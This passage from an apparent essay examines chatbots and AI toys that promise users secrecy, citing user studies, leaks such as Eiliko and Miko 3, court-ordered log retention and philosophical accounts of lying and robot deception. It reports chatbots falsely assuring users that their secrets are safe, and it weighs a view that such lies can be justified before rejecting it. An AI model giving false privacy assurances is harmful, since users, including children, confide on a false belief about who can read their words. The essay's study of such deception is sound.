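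Many of these users acted on that suspicion by giving false names, holding back photographs or using a separate email address. Others trusted the provider or had stopped caring. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it keeping too much, because their relationship with the companion depended on its memory. Learning that the operator stores everything could even reassure them.

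This is the best evidence for the operators' defence, but it comes from a small group. Chiu and Foote recruited partly through a Reddit community for Replika users, where people are likely to have read about the company's practices. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of chatbots in group chats with similar findings. Many participants underestimated how much the bots could see, but even those who knew a lot usually kept using the bots because they were useful.

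A chatbot's manner can also affect whether people think their words are kept. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American users in summer 2025 who had all at some point found a chatbot empathic. Almost all thought the empathy was simulated, and almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Most took no steps to protect themselves.

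A few participants in Cao and colleagues' study assumed that a company building an empathic chatbot would take more care of their data. One man thought ChatGPT's makers might read his chats and train on them, but he trusted Flourish, an app he saw as designed for emotional support, to protect what he told it without needing a promise. An explicit promise of secrecy would presumably make such trust easier, though the study didn't test one.

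### Knowing it and having it in mind

A person can know that companies store chats and still not think of it while typing about a divorce. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed this in ten computer science students, who probably know more than most people about how data is stored. The students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the material, and asked the students to treat it as real or as their own. They did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

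In the first session, the students thought aloud as they worked through the tasks. Eight of the ten showed no sign of considering privacy and gave the chatbot most of the sensitive details. One withheld some details at first but later stopped doing so, and the other barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings, although they were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

A few days later, the students did similar tasks, but when they tried to send a message containing certain personal details, a panel beside the chat listed those details with options to remove or disguise them. Three students anonymised everything the panel flagged and five anonymised some of it. The panel also displayed the built-in privacy controls, and five students used at least one of them. Four began cutting out details by hand before sending.

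In between, the students had learned little about ChatGPT that would explain this. The panel reminded them at the right moment and made the reminder easy to act on, but it also limited what they thought about. Only one student looked for sensitive details the panel had missed. Four others noticed some, such as a bank account number, or realised there might be some, but left them in.

The study had only ten students, and the panel always came in the second session, so practice may explain part of the change. The task also used a made-up housing contract rather than a real secret. A person describing her own affair might be more careful than the students were with an invented address, or she might get so caught up in it that she thinks even less about who else could read it. Interviewees describe the second reaction. One of Chiu and Foote's participants found it easy to "overshare, especially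 by mistake", and a few of Cao and colleagues' participants avoided voice chats because they expected to get carried away. The second reaction also fits the survey experiment by John and colleagues, in which thinking about phishing for a few minutes made people less open with a jokey web page.

A chatbot's promise of secrecy may mislead even a user who knows better, which weakens the claim that such promises deceive nobody. Suppose a user would say, if asked, that the company keeps her chats. One night she asks her companion whether it will tell anyone, and it says no. Asking made her think about who might see her chats, and the answer lets her stop thinking about it. She may still believe that the company keeps them, but she isn't using that belief to decide what to type next.

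None of these studies asked people whether they believed a promise that a chatbot had just made to them, so nobody can say how many people such a promise would mislead. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, a practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so the operators need nearly everyone to disbelieve the promise. Seven of 21 people wrongly expected legal protection. That sample is too small to measure the minority, but together with the surveys it suggests that the minority is unlikely to be tiny.

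### Children

Much less is known about children. The surveys and interviews described here recruited adults, so they cannot show how many 13-year-olds understand that a company stores their chats. The closest evidence is older and concerns other technology. In *Toys that Listen* (2017), McReynolds and colleagues watched children play with internet-connected toys and found that the children often did not realise other people might hear what they said to the toys. In a 2019 review of research on children's privacy online, Livingstone and colleagues found that children understand privacy best when it involves other people, such as a parent or a classmate, and have more trouble understanding what companies do.

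A child with that understanding could take "just between you and me" to mean that the toy won't tell her mother. She may be right, but it might never occur to her that a company receives her words. Teenagers probably know more, but the teenagers Barnes studied misjudged an audience that included their own parents.

Users may also tell chatbots about children. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 43 per cent of parents who used AI and had children at home had told it something they had kept from people such as a doctor, a friend or their own child, compared with 25 per cent of users without children at home. DuckDuckGo's summary claims the parents had never shared this with another person, which goes further than the survey's list of confidants supports. The survey doesn't show what the secrets were, but some were presumably about the children, who had no say in whether a company should keep that information.

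## What has happened when confided conversations were used or exposed

Some companies left confided conversations on unprotected servers, and some built sharing buttons that users misunderstood. Courts ordered OpenAI to keep chats and hand some over, while Meta let contractors read chats and used the chats to choose adverts. There is fairly good evidence of who could see the chats, but much less that any particular person was harmed. People embarrassed by a leak have little reason to publicise it, and perhaps nobody ever looked at most of the exposed chats.

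### Miko 3

Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a screen for a face. It cost $199 in 2025, and its maker, Miko, marketed it for children aged five to ten. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The box contained a card addressed "Dear best buddy". When a researcher asked the robot how it would feel if they left, it said it would be very sad and added, "You mean a lot to me".

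Freiberger reports in *AI Toys Are Teaching Kids About Sex and Chinese Politics* that the robot also told children "your thoughts and feelings are safe with me". He was summarising tests by US PIRG and by NBC News, whose reporters bought five toys for *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. He does not say which testers heard the line or what they had asked. Two senators who later investigated Miko did not mention the line in their letter to the company. The only evidence for it is therefore one second-hand report, which is much weaker than the recorded answers of Character.AI's therapist characters.

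Miko's privacy policy let the company store biometric data, which can include face scans, for up to "three years from the last date you accessed our product". The three years restarted each time a child used the robot, so if a child was scanned at five and kept using it until ten, Miko could keep the scan until the child was 13. The policy also covered information about users' "emotional states". Murray and colleagues found that it let Miko transcribe recordings on its servers, use the transcripts to improve speech recognition, and share some information with unnamed business and advertising partners.

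Miko's *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI* tells parents, "No voice recordings are stored." That could be true if the company deletes each recording after transcribing it, but the transcript would still contain the child's words.

The robot itself remembered very little. When a researcher told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked it to name that colour, it could not. The companion app did not appear to give parents any details of the conversations.

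In December 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Miko and five other toy companies about their safeguards. After Miko replied, the senators' staff captured the network traffic between a Miko 3 toy and the company. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies, from "thousands – if not tens of thousands – of discussions with children" dating back to December 2025. The senators reported this finding to Miko in a letter dated 11 February (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

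700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) quotes Miko's chief executive, Sneh Vaswani: "There has been no breach or leak of user data." He said that Miko does not store children's voice recordings and that no child's voice or personal information was publicly accessible. But NBC journalists viewed the database, which appeared to hold thousands of replies a day. The replies often included names and details of conversations, according to Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. The company took the files down after receiving the senators' letter.

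Vaswani may be right that the files contained no children's voices. If so, nobody could have used them to clone a child's voice for a scam, which is one of US PIRG's main fears about toys that record. But a robot's reply can reveal what the child said. If it answers, "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Ella", a stranger can infer that Ella told the robot her father had moved out.

Nobody has established how many children the files concerned or shown that anyone with bad intentions downloaded them. An unprotected store of audio caused the exposure, so it would have happened whatever the robot said about keeping thoughts safe. If Miko 3 did give that assurance, it may have led some children to say more, making some of the exposed replies more revealing.

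### Other security failures

A clearer case came to light in October 2026. Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, had bought an Eiliko, a small white robot made by Energize Lab, that August. According to LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026), he asked the robot whether it told anyone else what he said, and it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Hollister talked with it for ten minutes, and within minutes a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, had a complete transcript.

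Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently the entire active fleet, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. The service had analysed conversations to write descriptions of its users. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". Azdoufal's search for "suicide" returned passages from users asking about death.

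He could also change what the robot said. He altered the memory of Hollister's Eiliko, and it told him that his parents had died in a car accident. In a later test it gave him sexually explicit commands. Someone with this access could read what frightens a child and then make her robot talk about it. TechSpot does not report that anyone did, and Hollister was taking part in the test. The case shows that the promise was false and the exposure serious, but not that an ordinary user was harmed.

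Bondu, another talking toy, had a web portal meant to protect children by letting parents read their conversations. According to MLex, researchers reported in January 2026 that anyone with a Google account could use the portal to open transcripts of almost every conversation children had had with the toy. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) puts the number of transcripts in the tens of thousands. Bondu said it took the portal down and relaunched it the next day with authentication. None of these reports mentions a promise of secrecy from the toy.

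To give parents the view of their children's conversations that some child-safety groups ask for, Bondu had to keep readable transcripts.

In December 2026, Amazon began removing many AI toys from its store and introduced stricter checks on the rest (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

Adults' companion apps have leaked too. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that the Hong Kong developer of two apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from roughly 400,000 users on an open server. The files contained IP addresses and device identifiers instead of names, so a stranger would have needed other data to identify most people. Cybernews did not establish that anyone had done so.

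The best-known example of what can follow such a leak involved Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company with human therapists. In 2020 a criminal who had stolen its records published some patients' therapy notes and demanded money from thousands of others. A Finnish court convicted him in 2024. Vastaamo's therapists had a real duty of confidentiality, but that duty did not keep the database secure. None of the chatbot leaks described here has led to documented extortion on that scale, though the exposed messages could be just as intimate.

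### Conversations that users published by mistake

Until the end of July 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation by link could tick a box to make it discoverable. The explanation that the chat could then appear in web searches was in smaller text. Fast Company found almost 4,500 such conversations through Google, some of them about mental health, relationships and work. OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. By then others had copied many of the pages, and 404 Media later reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000.

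Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave users less warning. Its share button created a web page that search engines could list, and Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. Those users had chosen to create a link, but many probably expected only the recipient to open it.

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed called Discover. By June, reporters were finding posts there about medical problems, legal trouble and family disputes, some under accounts that identified the user. Meta said chats stayed private unless people went through several steps to share them, and it added a clearer warning. Still, some of the posts were so personal that the users almost certainly hadn't realized they were making them public.

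These users lost privacy even if nothing else happened to them, and the loss was obvious for those who posted under their own names. The reports do not show how many later lost, for example, a job or a relationship. They attribute the mistakes to confusing interfaces, not to a chatbot's promise of secrecy.

### Lawsuits and police requests

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI had told users that deleted and temporary chats would normally leave its systems within 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts, which hundreds of millions of people used, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements.

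Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, asked to intervene in the case because he had entered sensitive information and expected that deleting his chats would erase them. Wang denied his request. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months, but the company kept some data from April to September in a separate store with restricted access.

In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations did not become public, because the sample was for lawyers and experts working under a protective order. No one has identified a user harmed by the disclosure. Users did lose control over when their conversations were deleted, although OpenAI's terms had made an exception for legal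 obligations.

Police can seek a single user's chats. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for data on a user because of what he had typed into ChatGPT. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of child-abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about his prompts. They identified him largely from other things he said. According to Forbes, OpenAI disclosed information on 132 accounts to governments in the second half of 2024, a tiny share of its users.

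People can face severe consequences when a court sees what they told a chatbot. Bradley Heppner ran that risk when prosecutors obtained his exchanges with Claude. Whether the exposure wrongs the person depends on the case. Few people would say that a warrant wronged the administrator of an abuse site, but someone whose spouse's lawyer obtains a year of late-night messages might reasonably feel wronged, even if the judge was right to allow it.

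### Reviewers and advertisers

In August 2025, Business Insider spoke to four contractors who had reviewed conversations with Meta's AI. They described users treating the chatbot as a friend, a therapist or a lover, and said the chats could include names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. One estimated that more than half of the chats they reviewed contained personal information. Meta said it had strict rules on who could see personal data, and its terms warned users that people might review their chats.

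The contractors' account shows that human review can expose identifiable people, but it does not show that anyone misused what the contractors read, or how many users were affected. Earlier that year, Meta's therapist characters had told testers that conversations were completely confidential, but nobody has shown that the contractors read chats containing that promise.

On 16 December 2025, Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and adverts they saw on its services. For example, the company said, someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI when the company announced the change. Meta notified users in advance, but they could not opt out while still using the AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

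Meta said it would not target adverts using conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Debt, divorce and unemployment were not on that list, so adverts based on them could reveal a secret such as a lost job, though no one has documented such a case. An advert aimed at someone in financial trouble might also lead to a bad loan, but the borrower would struggle to prove that the chat prompted the advert.

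### The part the chatbot's promise played

| Case | False assurance from the chatbot itself | Injury shown |
|---|---|---|
| Eiliko | Yes, to a reporter | None to an ordinary user |
| Miko 3 | One second-hand report | None beyond the exposure |
| Bondu | None reported | None beyond the exposure |
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat | None reported | None beyond the exposure |
| Shared ChatGPT and Grok links | None reported | Private details in search results |
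| Meta AI's public feed | None reported | Private details published, some under identifiable accounts |
| Preservation and production of ChatGPT logs | None reported | Loss of control over deletion |
| Warrant for a user's ChatGPT data | None reported | Disclosure to investigators |
| Meta's human reviewers | Heard by testers, but not shown in the reviewed chats | Strangers read identifiable chats |
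| Meta's advertising | Heard by testers, but not linked to adverts | None shown |

All of these events could have happened without a false assurance, since a server can be exposed and a judge can order a company to keep its records whatever a chatbot has promised. The promise could have added to the harm by leading people to confide things they would otherwise have withheld. Showing that it did would require a transcript in which a user hesitated, received the assurance and then disclosed something that later reached the wrong person. None of the reports on these cases describes such a transcript.

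### What Replika users described

In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues looked for signs of harm in what Replika users wrote to each other. In May 2024 they collected 1,993 posts from the largest Reddit community for the app. They analysed 111 of them, along with 4,401 comments, and stopped when new posts produced no new themes.

Many users said their companion chatbots comforted them. One called a Replika a sounding board in difficult times, and others said it eased their loneliness. Users told their companions about their daily lives, mental health and sexual preferences. One user thought Replika's requests for personal information and secrets could lead to a kind of dependency.

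Most of the distress followed changes to the software. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, restricted erotic role-play, and users said that their companions' personalities changed. After this and other updates, some companions forgot names, became hostile or ended the relationship. Users called this "post-update blues". One compared it to psychological abuse, and another described lasting bitterness after trusting Replika with "my deepest personal emotions". Users also described violent replies during role-play, and one was shaken when a companion said it loved them and then began talking about divorce.

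Users raised privacy explicitly in only a few discussions. Some worried about adverts, data sales or blackmail, but gave no evidence that these had happened to them. One asked how conversations could be private if other organisations used them. Another had become hesitant to discuss intimate subjects, and said that Replika sometimes switched to erotic role-play and then promised not to disclose anything to Luka, the company that ran it.

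When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed Replika, users who regretted a confession could not delete individual messages or their chat history without deleting their whole account. Mozilla found no guarantee that even deleting the account would erase them.

The study shows that users described these experiences, but not how common they were. About half of the posts originally collected were the most popular of 2023, the year of the role-play restrictions, so anger about updates was likely to dominate. All the posts were in English, and the researchers knew nothing about the users' ages or circumstances. They did not interview anyone or check whether events had happened as described. They reworded quotations to protect users' identities, so the wording may not be the users' own.

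### Betrayal without a leak

A user can feel betrayed even if nobody outside the company sees what she wrote. Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot about an affair because it has promised that nobody will know. She later reads that the company stores every message and lets staff review some of them. Her husband has not found out, and perhaps no reviewer has opened that conversation. She can still feel foolish for trusting the chatbot and angry that its false promise led her to confide in it.

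The Replika posts are only indirect evidence for this harm. They show that people can feel hurt and betrayed, sometimes intensely, by a companion they know is artificial. But most of that hurt came from losing a familiar personality, while the woman in this example has learned that someone else could have read her conversations all along. ELIZA's users objected to having their conversations examined, which is closer to her situation, though ELIZA had not promised them secrecy.

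In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose human volunteers answer people in distress by text message, had shared anonymised data from conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. The charity said it had disclosed the practice in its terms and protected people's identities. Some former volunteers and privacy experts thought somebody in crisis could not meaningfully agree to such terms. After several days of criticism, the charity ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. The reaction shows that people can object to the reuse of confidences even when nothing has leaked, but the critics had not necessarily sent any of the messages themselves.

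Users would plausibly feel betrayed if they learned that a chatbot's promise of secrecy was false, and scattered accounts describe related feelings. But none of the studies discussed here measured how people felt before and after learning this, and there is no good estimate of how many users ever find out.

### Reluctance to seek help afterwards

The more serious fear is that someone who feels betrayed by a chatbot will stop confiding in anyone, including a doctor or therapist. There is less evidence for this than for the feeling of betrayal. The Replika user who became hesitant about intimate subjects was holding back from the chatbot, but another user said that discussing feelings with a companion chatbot had made it easier to be vulnerable in other parts of life. Two posts are too few to show which response is more common, and neither describes someone who avoided professional help after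 discovering a broken promise.

Some indirect evidence comes from medicine. Agaku and colleagues (2014) analysed a national survey of nearly 4,000 American adults, about 12 per cent of whom said they had withheld information from a healthcare provider because of concerns about privacy or security. The survey shows that worry about records can make patients less candid, which may lead a doctor to miss a diagnosis. It does not show that a breach caused the worry, and the patients who withheld information had still gone to the doctor.

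People who stop trusting a chatbot might turn to a friend or a therapist instead and be better off. That is harder for those who chose the chatbot because they could not afford a therapist or had nobody else to tell. A survey that recorded only whether people stopped using the app would not show whether they found someone else to confide in.

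## When a chatbot may say that a conversation is private

A false promise of secrecy can wrong someone even if nothing leaks. A man who swears to keep his friend's secret while a recorder runs in his pocket treats the friend badly, whether or not he ever plays the recording. But some of what chatbots say about privacy is true, and some is part of a fictional story, so it takes some care to tell which statements wrong the user in this way.

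### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists more than a dozen definitions of lying. On the traditional one, a person lies by telling someone else something she believes is false, intending them to believe it. It is still a lie if nobody believes it or if it turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false, but the comrade happens to be there.

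On the traditional definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes is false, so a failed attempt doesn't count. Deceiving doesn't require words, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Some philosophers also count it as deceiving to keep someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. The student in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews wrongly assumed that her chatbot's terms gave her a therapist's confidentiality. On that view, a person who knew better and reassured her would have deceived her by keeping her in that belief.

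A true statement can mislead too. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with him last night. Mary has not lied under the traditional definition, but she has used a true statement to suggest a false one. Philosophers call this paltering.

"I won't tell anyone" can work like Mary's answer. It is often literally true of a chatbot, because an ordinary one has no way to call the user's husband. But the user asked because she wants to know whether anyone will find out. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect each other to be informative and relevant, so she will expect the answer to mention any other way her words could get out. When it mentions none, she concludes that nobody else will see the chat, which is false if the company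 stores it and lets reviewers read it. A receptionist who says "I won't tell anyone" while a security camera records the sound misleads a visitor in the same way.

When a servant tells a caller that "Madam is not at home", both may understand this polite formula to mean that she doesn't want visitors, and many philosophers would not call it a lie. The same reasoning could excuse a chatbot's promise of secrecy only if users knew not to take it literally, and many do not.

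### When nobody meant to deceive

Lying and deception, as traditionally defined, both require an intention. Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions, so a chatbot may be unable to lie or deceive. When it promises secrecy, it is probably imitating what a friend or therapist would say, and nobody at the company wrote the sentence. A user could therefore end up with a false belief about who reads her words even though, by these definitions, nobody had deceived her.

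The puzzle hardly arises for a scripted toy, because a person can lie through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine. If whoever wrote My Friend Cayla's line "I promise not to tell anyone" knew where the children's speech was sent and meant them to believe the promise, that person lied to them through the doll.

A chatbot's generated replies can count as deceptive if deception doesn't require intention. Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by accident, and biologists call an edible butterfly's markings deceptive if they make birds mistake it for a poisonous one. Others reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and call accidental ones "misleading". Whichever word is used, the user has the same false belief and runs the same risk.

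The people who run a chatbot can be responsible for its false promises even if they don't want users to believe them. Suppose a shopkeeper puts up a sign that wrongly promises refunds. At first she has made a mistake. If customers complain and she leaves the sign up, she is responsible for what the next customer believes, even if she would prefer that nobody read it. Similarly, an operator that learns its characters promise confidentiality and keeps them running unchanged is responsible if it can foresee that users will believe the promise and has a reasonable way to prevent it. Character.AI was in this position by January 2026, seven months after the public complaint about its therapist characters.

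No company can guarantee that its chatbot will never say something false, so one false promise of secrecy among millions of replies is a much less serious fault than the same promise from all five characters in a test. The company's responsibility grows with how often the false promise appears, how much harm it could do and how easily the company could correct it.

### Robots that seem to look away

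Ethicists worked on a version of this problem before chatbots became common. *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. Four concern collecting little data, stating its purpose, limiting its use, and giving people feedback and a say. The other is "honest anthropomorphism", which means a robot's human-like features should not give people a false picture of what it can do.

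A robot's eyes could turn away from a person while a hidden camera keeps recording. People relax when somebody looks away because they take it to mean they aren't being watched. *Block that metaphor* (Grossman, 2018) describes the wider worry that designers will use people's expectations of one another to entice them into disclosing more than they would if they understood the situation.

Leong and Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) takes up the opposite idea, dishonest anthropomorphism, and classifies the ways human-like design can mislead and the harms that follow. It cites psychological research showing that people respond automatically to human-like features. A user who knows she is dealing with a machine may therefore still relax when it looks away. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from people.

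A chatbot can suggest that a conversation is private by describing a physical gesture. In the US PIRG test, Character.AI's psychiatrist character described itself putting its notebook aside. In a consulting room, a patient would take this to mean that the doctor had stopped taking notes, but Character.AI continued to store the conversation.

Grossman reports an objection raised at a scholarly conference: all interface design steers people, and laws already bar unfair and deceptive practices, so perhaps regulators should look for abuse instead of dishonesty. This is a good reason not to treat every robot's smile as fraud. The objection is weaker against a chatbot's claim about whether it records a conversation, because such a claim is usually either true or false.

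### Why Danaher calls it betrayal

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that critics of dishonest anthropomorphism have run together two different things. He distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception:

- **External state deception** is a false signal about the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** is a signal that the robot has a capacity or feeling that it lacks.
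- **Hidden state deception** is a signal that conceals a capacity the robot does have, as when it averts its eyes and keeps filming.

Danaher thinks that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. Nobody can see into another person's mind, so people judge each other's affection by behaviour. If a robot behaves like a friend consistently and completely enough, he argues, its user has as much reason to accept the friendship as anyone has to accept a human one. His argument is harder to accept for a language model, which has learned from human writing and could produce affectionate sentences with or without feeling anything.

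He considers hidden state deception much worse, for a reason he takes from Avishai Margalit's book *On Betrayal*. Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as a sale under a contract, from thick ones, such as friendship and family. People in a thick relation share a history and a sense of belonging, and owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives one of them good reason to rethink what the relation meant. It typically involves a third party, as an affair does.

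Companies market some robots as companions and design them to form friendships with their owners. Danaher argues that the makers should not then escape the duty of loyalty by pointing out that the companion is a machine. Secretly recording an owner for a company would be objectionable even if the robot only served coffee, but a companion robot that did so would also be betraying a friendship to a third party.

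Danaher wrote about robots with bodies, so his scheme fits chatbots imperfectly. If the chatbot and the company's servers count as one machine, saying "nobody will see this" conceals something the machine does. If only the language model counts, the stored copy is part of the outside world, and the promise is external state deception. He allows that such deception can also be a betrayal if it undermines a close relationship.

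Danaher's argument also seems to require that a person can really be friends with a machine, which many readers will reject. They can still keep most of his conclusion if they base the duty on the user's trust, which is real and which the company invited and profits from. Danaher himself mentions fiduciary duties as a way to protect users without assuming friendship.

He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for another man to send. When a companion chatbot asks a user to confide in it, the request might serve the user, who needs to talk, or the operator, which wants her to keep using it.

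Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether other people see these differences. They gave each of 498 participants one of three stories. In one, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In another, a robot shop worker complains that it will be sore tomorrow. In the third, a robot housekeeper secretly films a guest in a holiday home.

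| Story | Kind of deception | How deceptive, 0 to 100 | Approval, −100 to +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carer | External state | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| The shop worker | Superficial state | 60.4 | −39.3 |
| The housekeeper | Hidden state | 78.3 | −74.6 |

The ratings fit Danaher's view that concealment is the worst of the three, but people also disapproved of the shop worker's complaints, which he would mostly excuse. The stories differed in other ways too. The carer had a kind motive, and secret filming in a home angers people even when no robot is involved. The housekeeper never claimed that it wasn't filming, so the experiment didn't test how people judge a false assurance.

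About 80 per cent of those who read about the robot housekeeper thought somebody besides the robot had been deceptive, and most of them named the owner or manager of the house. People apparently find it easy to blame whoever owns or runs a machine.

### Judging a deception by its effects

Other ethicists judge a deception only by its effects on people, not by intention or loyalty. In an article in Technology and Society, the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggests that deception might be valuable for calming a panicking person during a rescue or managing patients with dementia. He does not claim that this makes it ethical. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose work Danaher discusses, go further and argue that robots should sometimes deceive people for the greater good.

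On this view, a chatbot could be right to promise falsely that "nobody will know" if the promise persuades a suicidal man to talk, the conversation helps him, and the company deletes the chat unread. A supporter would argue that honesty would have done him no good if it had kept him silent. The view can also be stricter than the traditional one, because a harmful deception counts as wrong even if nobody intended it.

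The effects of a false promise of privacy are hard to predict. Researchers have not shown that it helps people more than a truthful reassurance, so the argument for lying to rescue someone depends on a benefit that nobody has measured. The company would also be judging a risk that falls on the user, while it benefits if she keeps using the chatbot. And because a chatbot is in effect following a policy across millions of conversations, users may learn that it lies about privacy when a lie seems likely to help. They would then have less reason to believe it when it tells the truth, including in a crisis.

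The effects on people who confide in a chatbot still matter because they help show how serious a false promise is. They are also the main problem with a request for secrecy, since a request makes no claim that could be false.

### Four questions and six cases

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about anything a chatbot says about secrecy:

1. What would a reasonable user take it to mean in this conversation?
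2. Is that true of this service?
3. Might the user rely on it and lose something?
4. Did the user knowingly agree to a pretence?

A chatbot is honest in saying that a conversation is private if the statement is true as the user would understand it. A false statement can be excused only if the user has agreed to a pretence, and how serious the wrong is depends on the harm that comes from relying on it. The legal test for deception begins similarly but gives less weight to consent.

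| What the chatbot says | What the user would take it to mean | True? | Possible cost | Agreed pretence? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anything you share is confidential", on a service that trains on chats | The company will guard this as a therapist would | No | High | No | No |
| "I won't remember this", with logs kept | Often, that no record will remain | Only of the chatbot's memory | Moderate to high | No | Only with the rest of the facts |
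| "Only we know this", inside a labelled story | The characters share a secret | Yes, in the story | Low | Yes | Yes |
| "Only we know this", after the user steps outside the story to ask | Nobody else can see the chat | No | High | No longer | No |
| "Let's not tell your mum", to a child | She should hide this | Not a claim | High | A child cannot safely agree | No |
| "The company that runs me can't read this", on a suitably encrypted service | What it says | Yes | Low | Not needed | Yes |

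A patient who is told that a conversation is confidential expects the listener to use her words to help her, and would be surprised to learn that a company was using them to build a product. Models can also sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. An operator could argue that training is not disclosure because a computer processes the text and perhaps no person reads it, but this defence fails if the company also lets staff or contractors review chats.

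Whether "I won't remember this" is a complete and honest answer depends on what the user wants to know. It is enough for a user who asks whether she must mention her nut allergy again next week. But if she asks before describing an affair, she is worried about records, and the answer covers only the chatbot's memory. The chatbot can fix this by adding how long the company keeps a copy of the conversation, such as 30 days.

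A promise of secrecy can be harmless inside a story. A novelist doesn't lie by writing false sentences, because she doesn't intend readers to believe them. The philosopher Jennifer Saul holds that a person lies only if she takes herself to be in a setting where speakers vouch for the truth of what they say. A user and a chatbot playing two pirates who have buried treasure are not in such a setting. Coeckelbergh treats technological illusions as performances that the user helps to create. That description fits an adult who invented the pirates and asked for the scene much better than it fits a lonely person who opened a character called Therapist.

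The user can also step out of the story by asking a sincere question, such as "Wait, seriously, can anyone read this?" She now wants a true answer from the service, so a promise of secrecy that was harmless as fiction becomes a false statement. Similarly, an actor who speaks a line about dying is no longer just acting if he means the audience to believe that he himself is ill. When it's unclear whether the question is part of the story, the chatbot should briefly step out of character, because a false answer could expose a real secret for years, which is worse than spoiling a scene for a moment.

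Asking a child to keep a secret is wrong when it could shut out the adults who might notice a problem. A chatbot that helps a girl plan her mother's birthday present can still suggest keeping it a surprise, because the secret ends on a known day and her father can know about it.

Danaher expects that people will sometimes want a loyal robot to mislead outsiders for them, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. A teenager might want a chatbot to mislead her parents in the same way, and if her father is violent, she may have good reason not to tell him what she has confided. A chatbot can respect that without asking her to hide anything, by saying that she doesn't have to tell her father and asking which other adult she trusts.

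A chatbot on an encrypted service may say that a conversation is private only if its wording matches what the technology does. "The company that runs me can't read this" may be accurate if the service runs inspected software in a secure enclave, though a rare attack on the chip could still expose the conversation. "Nobody will ever read this" is false even there, because someone might pick up the user's phone. On an ordinary service, "your messages are encrypted" is true but misleading as an answer to who can read them, because the operator holds the key. A chatbot could also misuse a true assurance by repeating it to press a reluctant user to reveal more.

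### Where the four views agree and differ

Critics of deception, defenders of make-believe, supporters of truthful promises and people who fear secrecy itself can all accept the pirates' secret between adults. They should also agree that neither fiction nor comfort is a reason for a chatbot to separate the child from her mother.

Most people in this debate would reject a false assurance of confidentiality, but someone who defends comforting falsehoods could accept it for a user who would otherwise confide in nobody. To justify it, the defender would need evidence that a truthful and equally warm answer would have failed. People who defend make-believe have no such reason to accept a false answer to a sincere question, because their argument depends on the user knowing that the answer is fiction.

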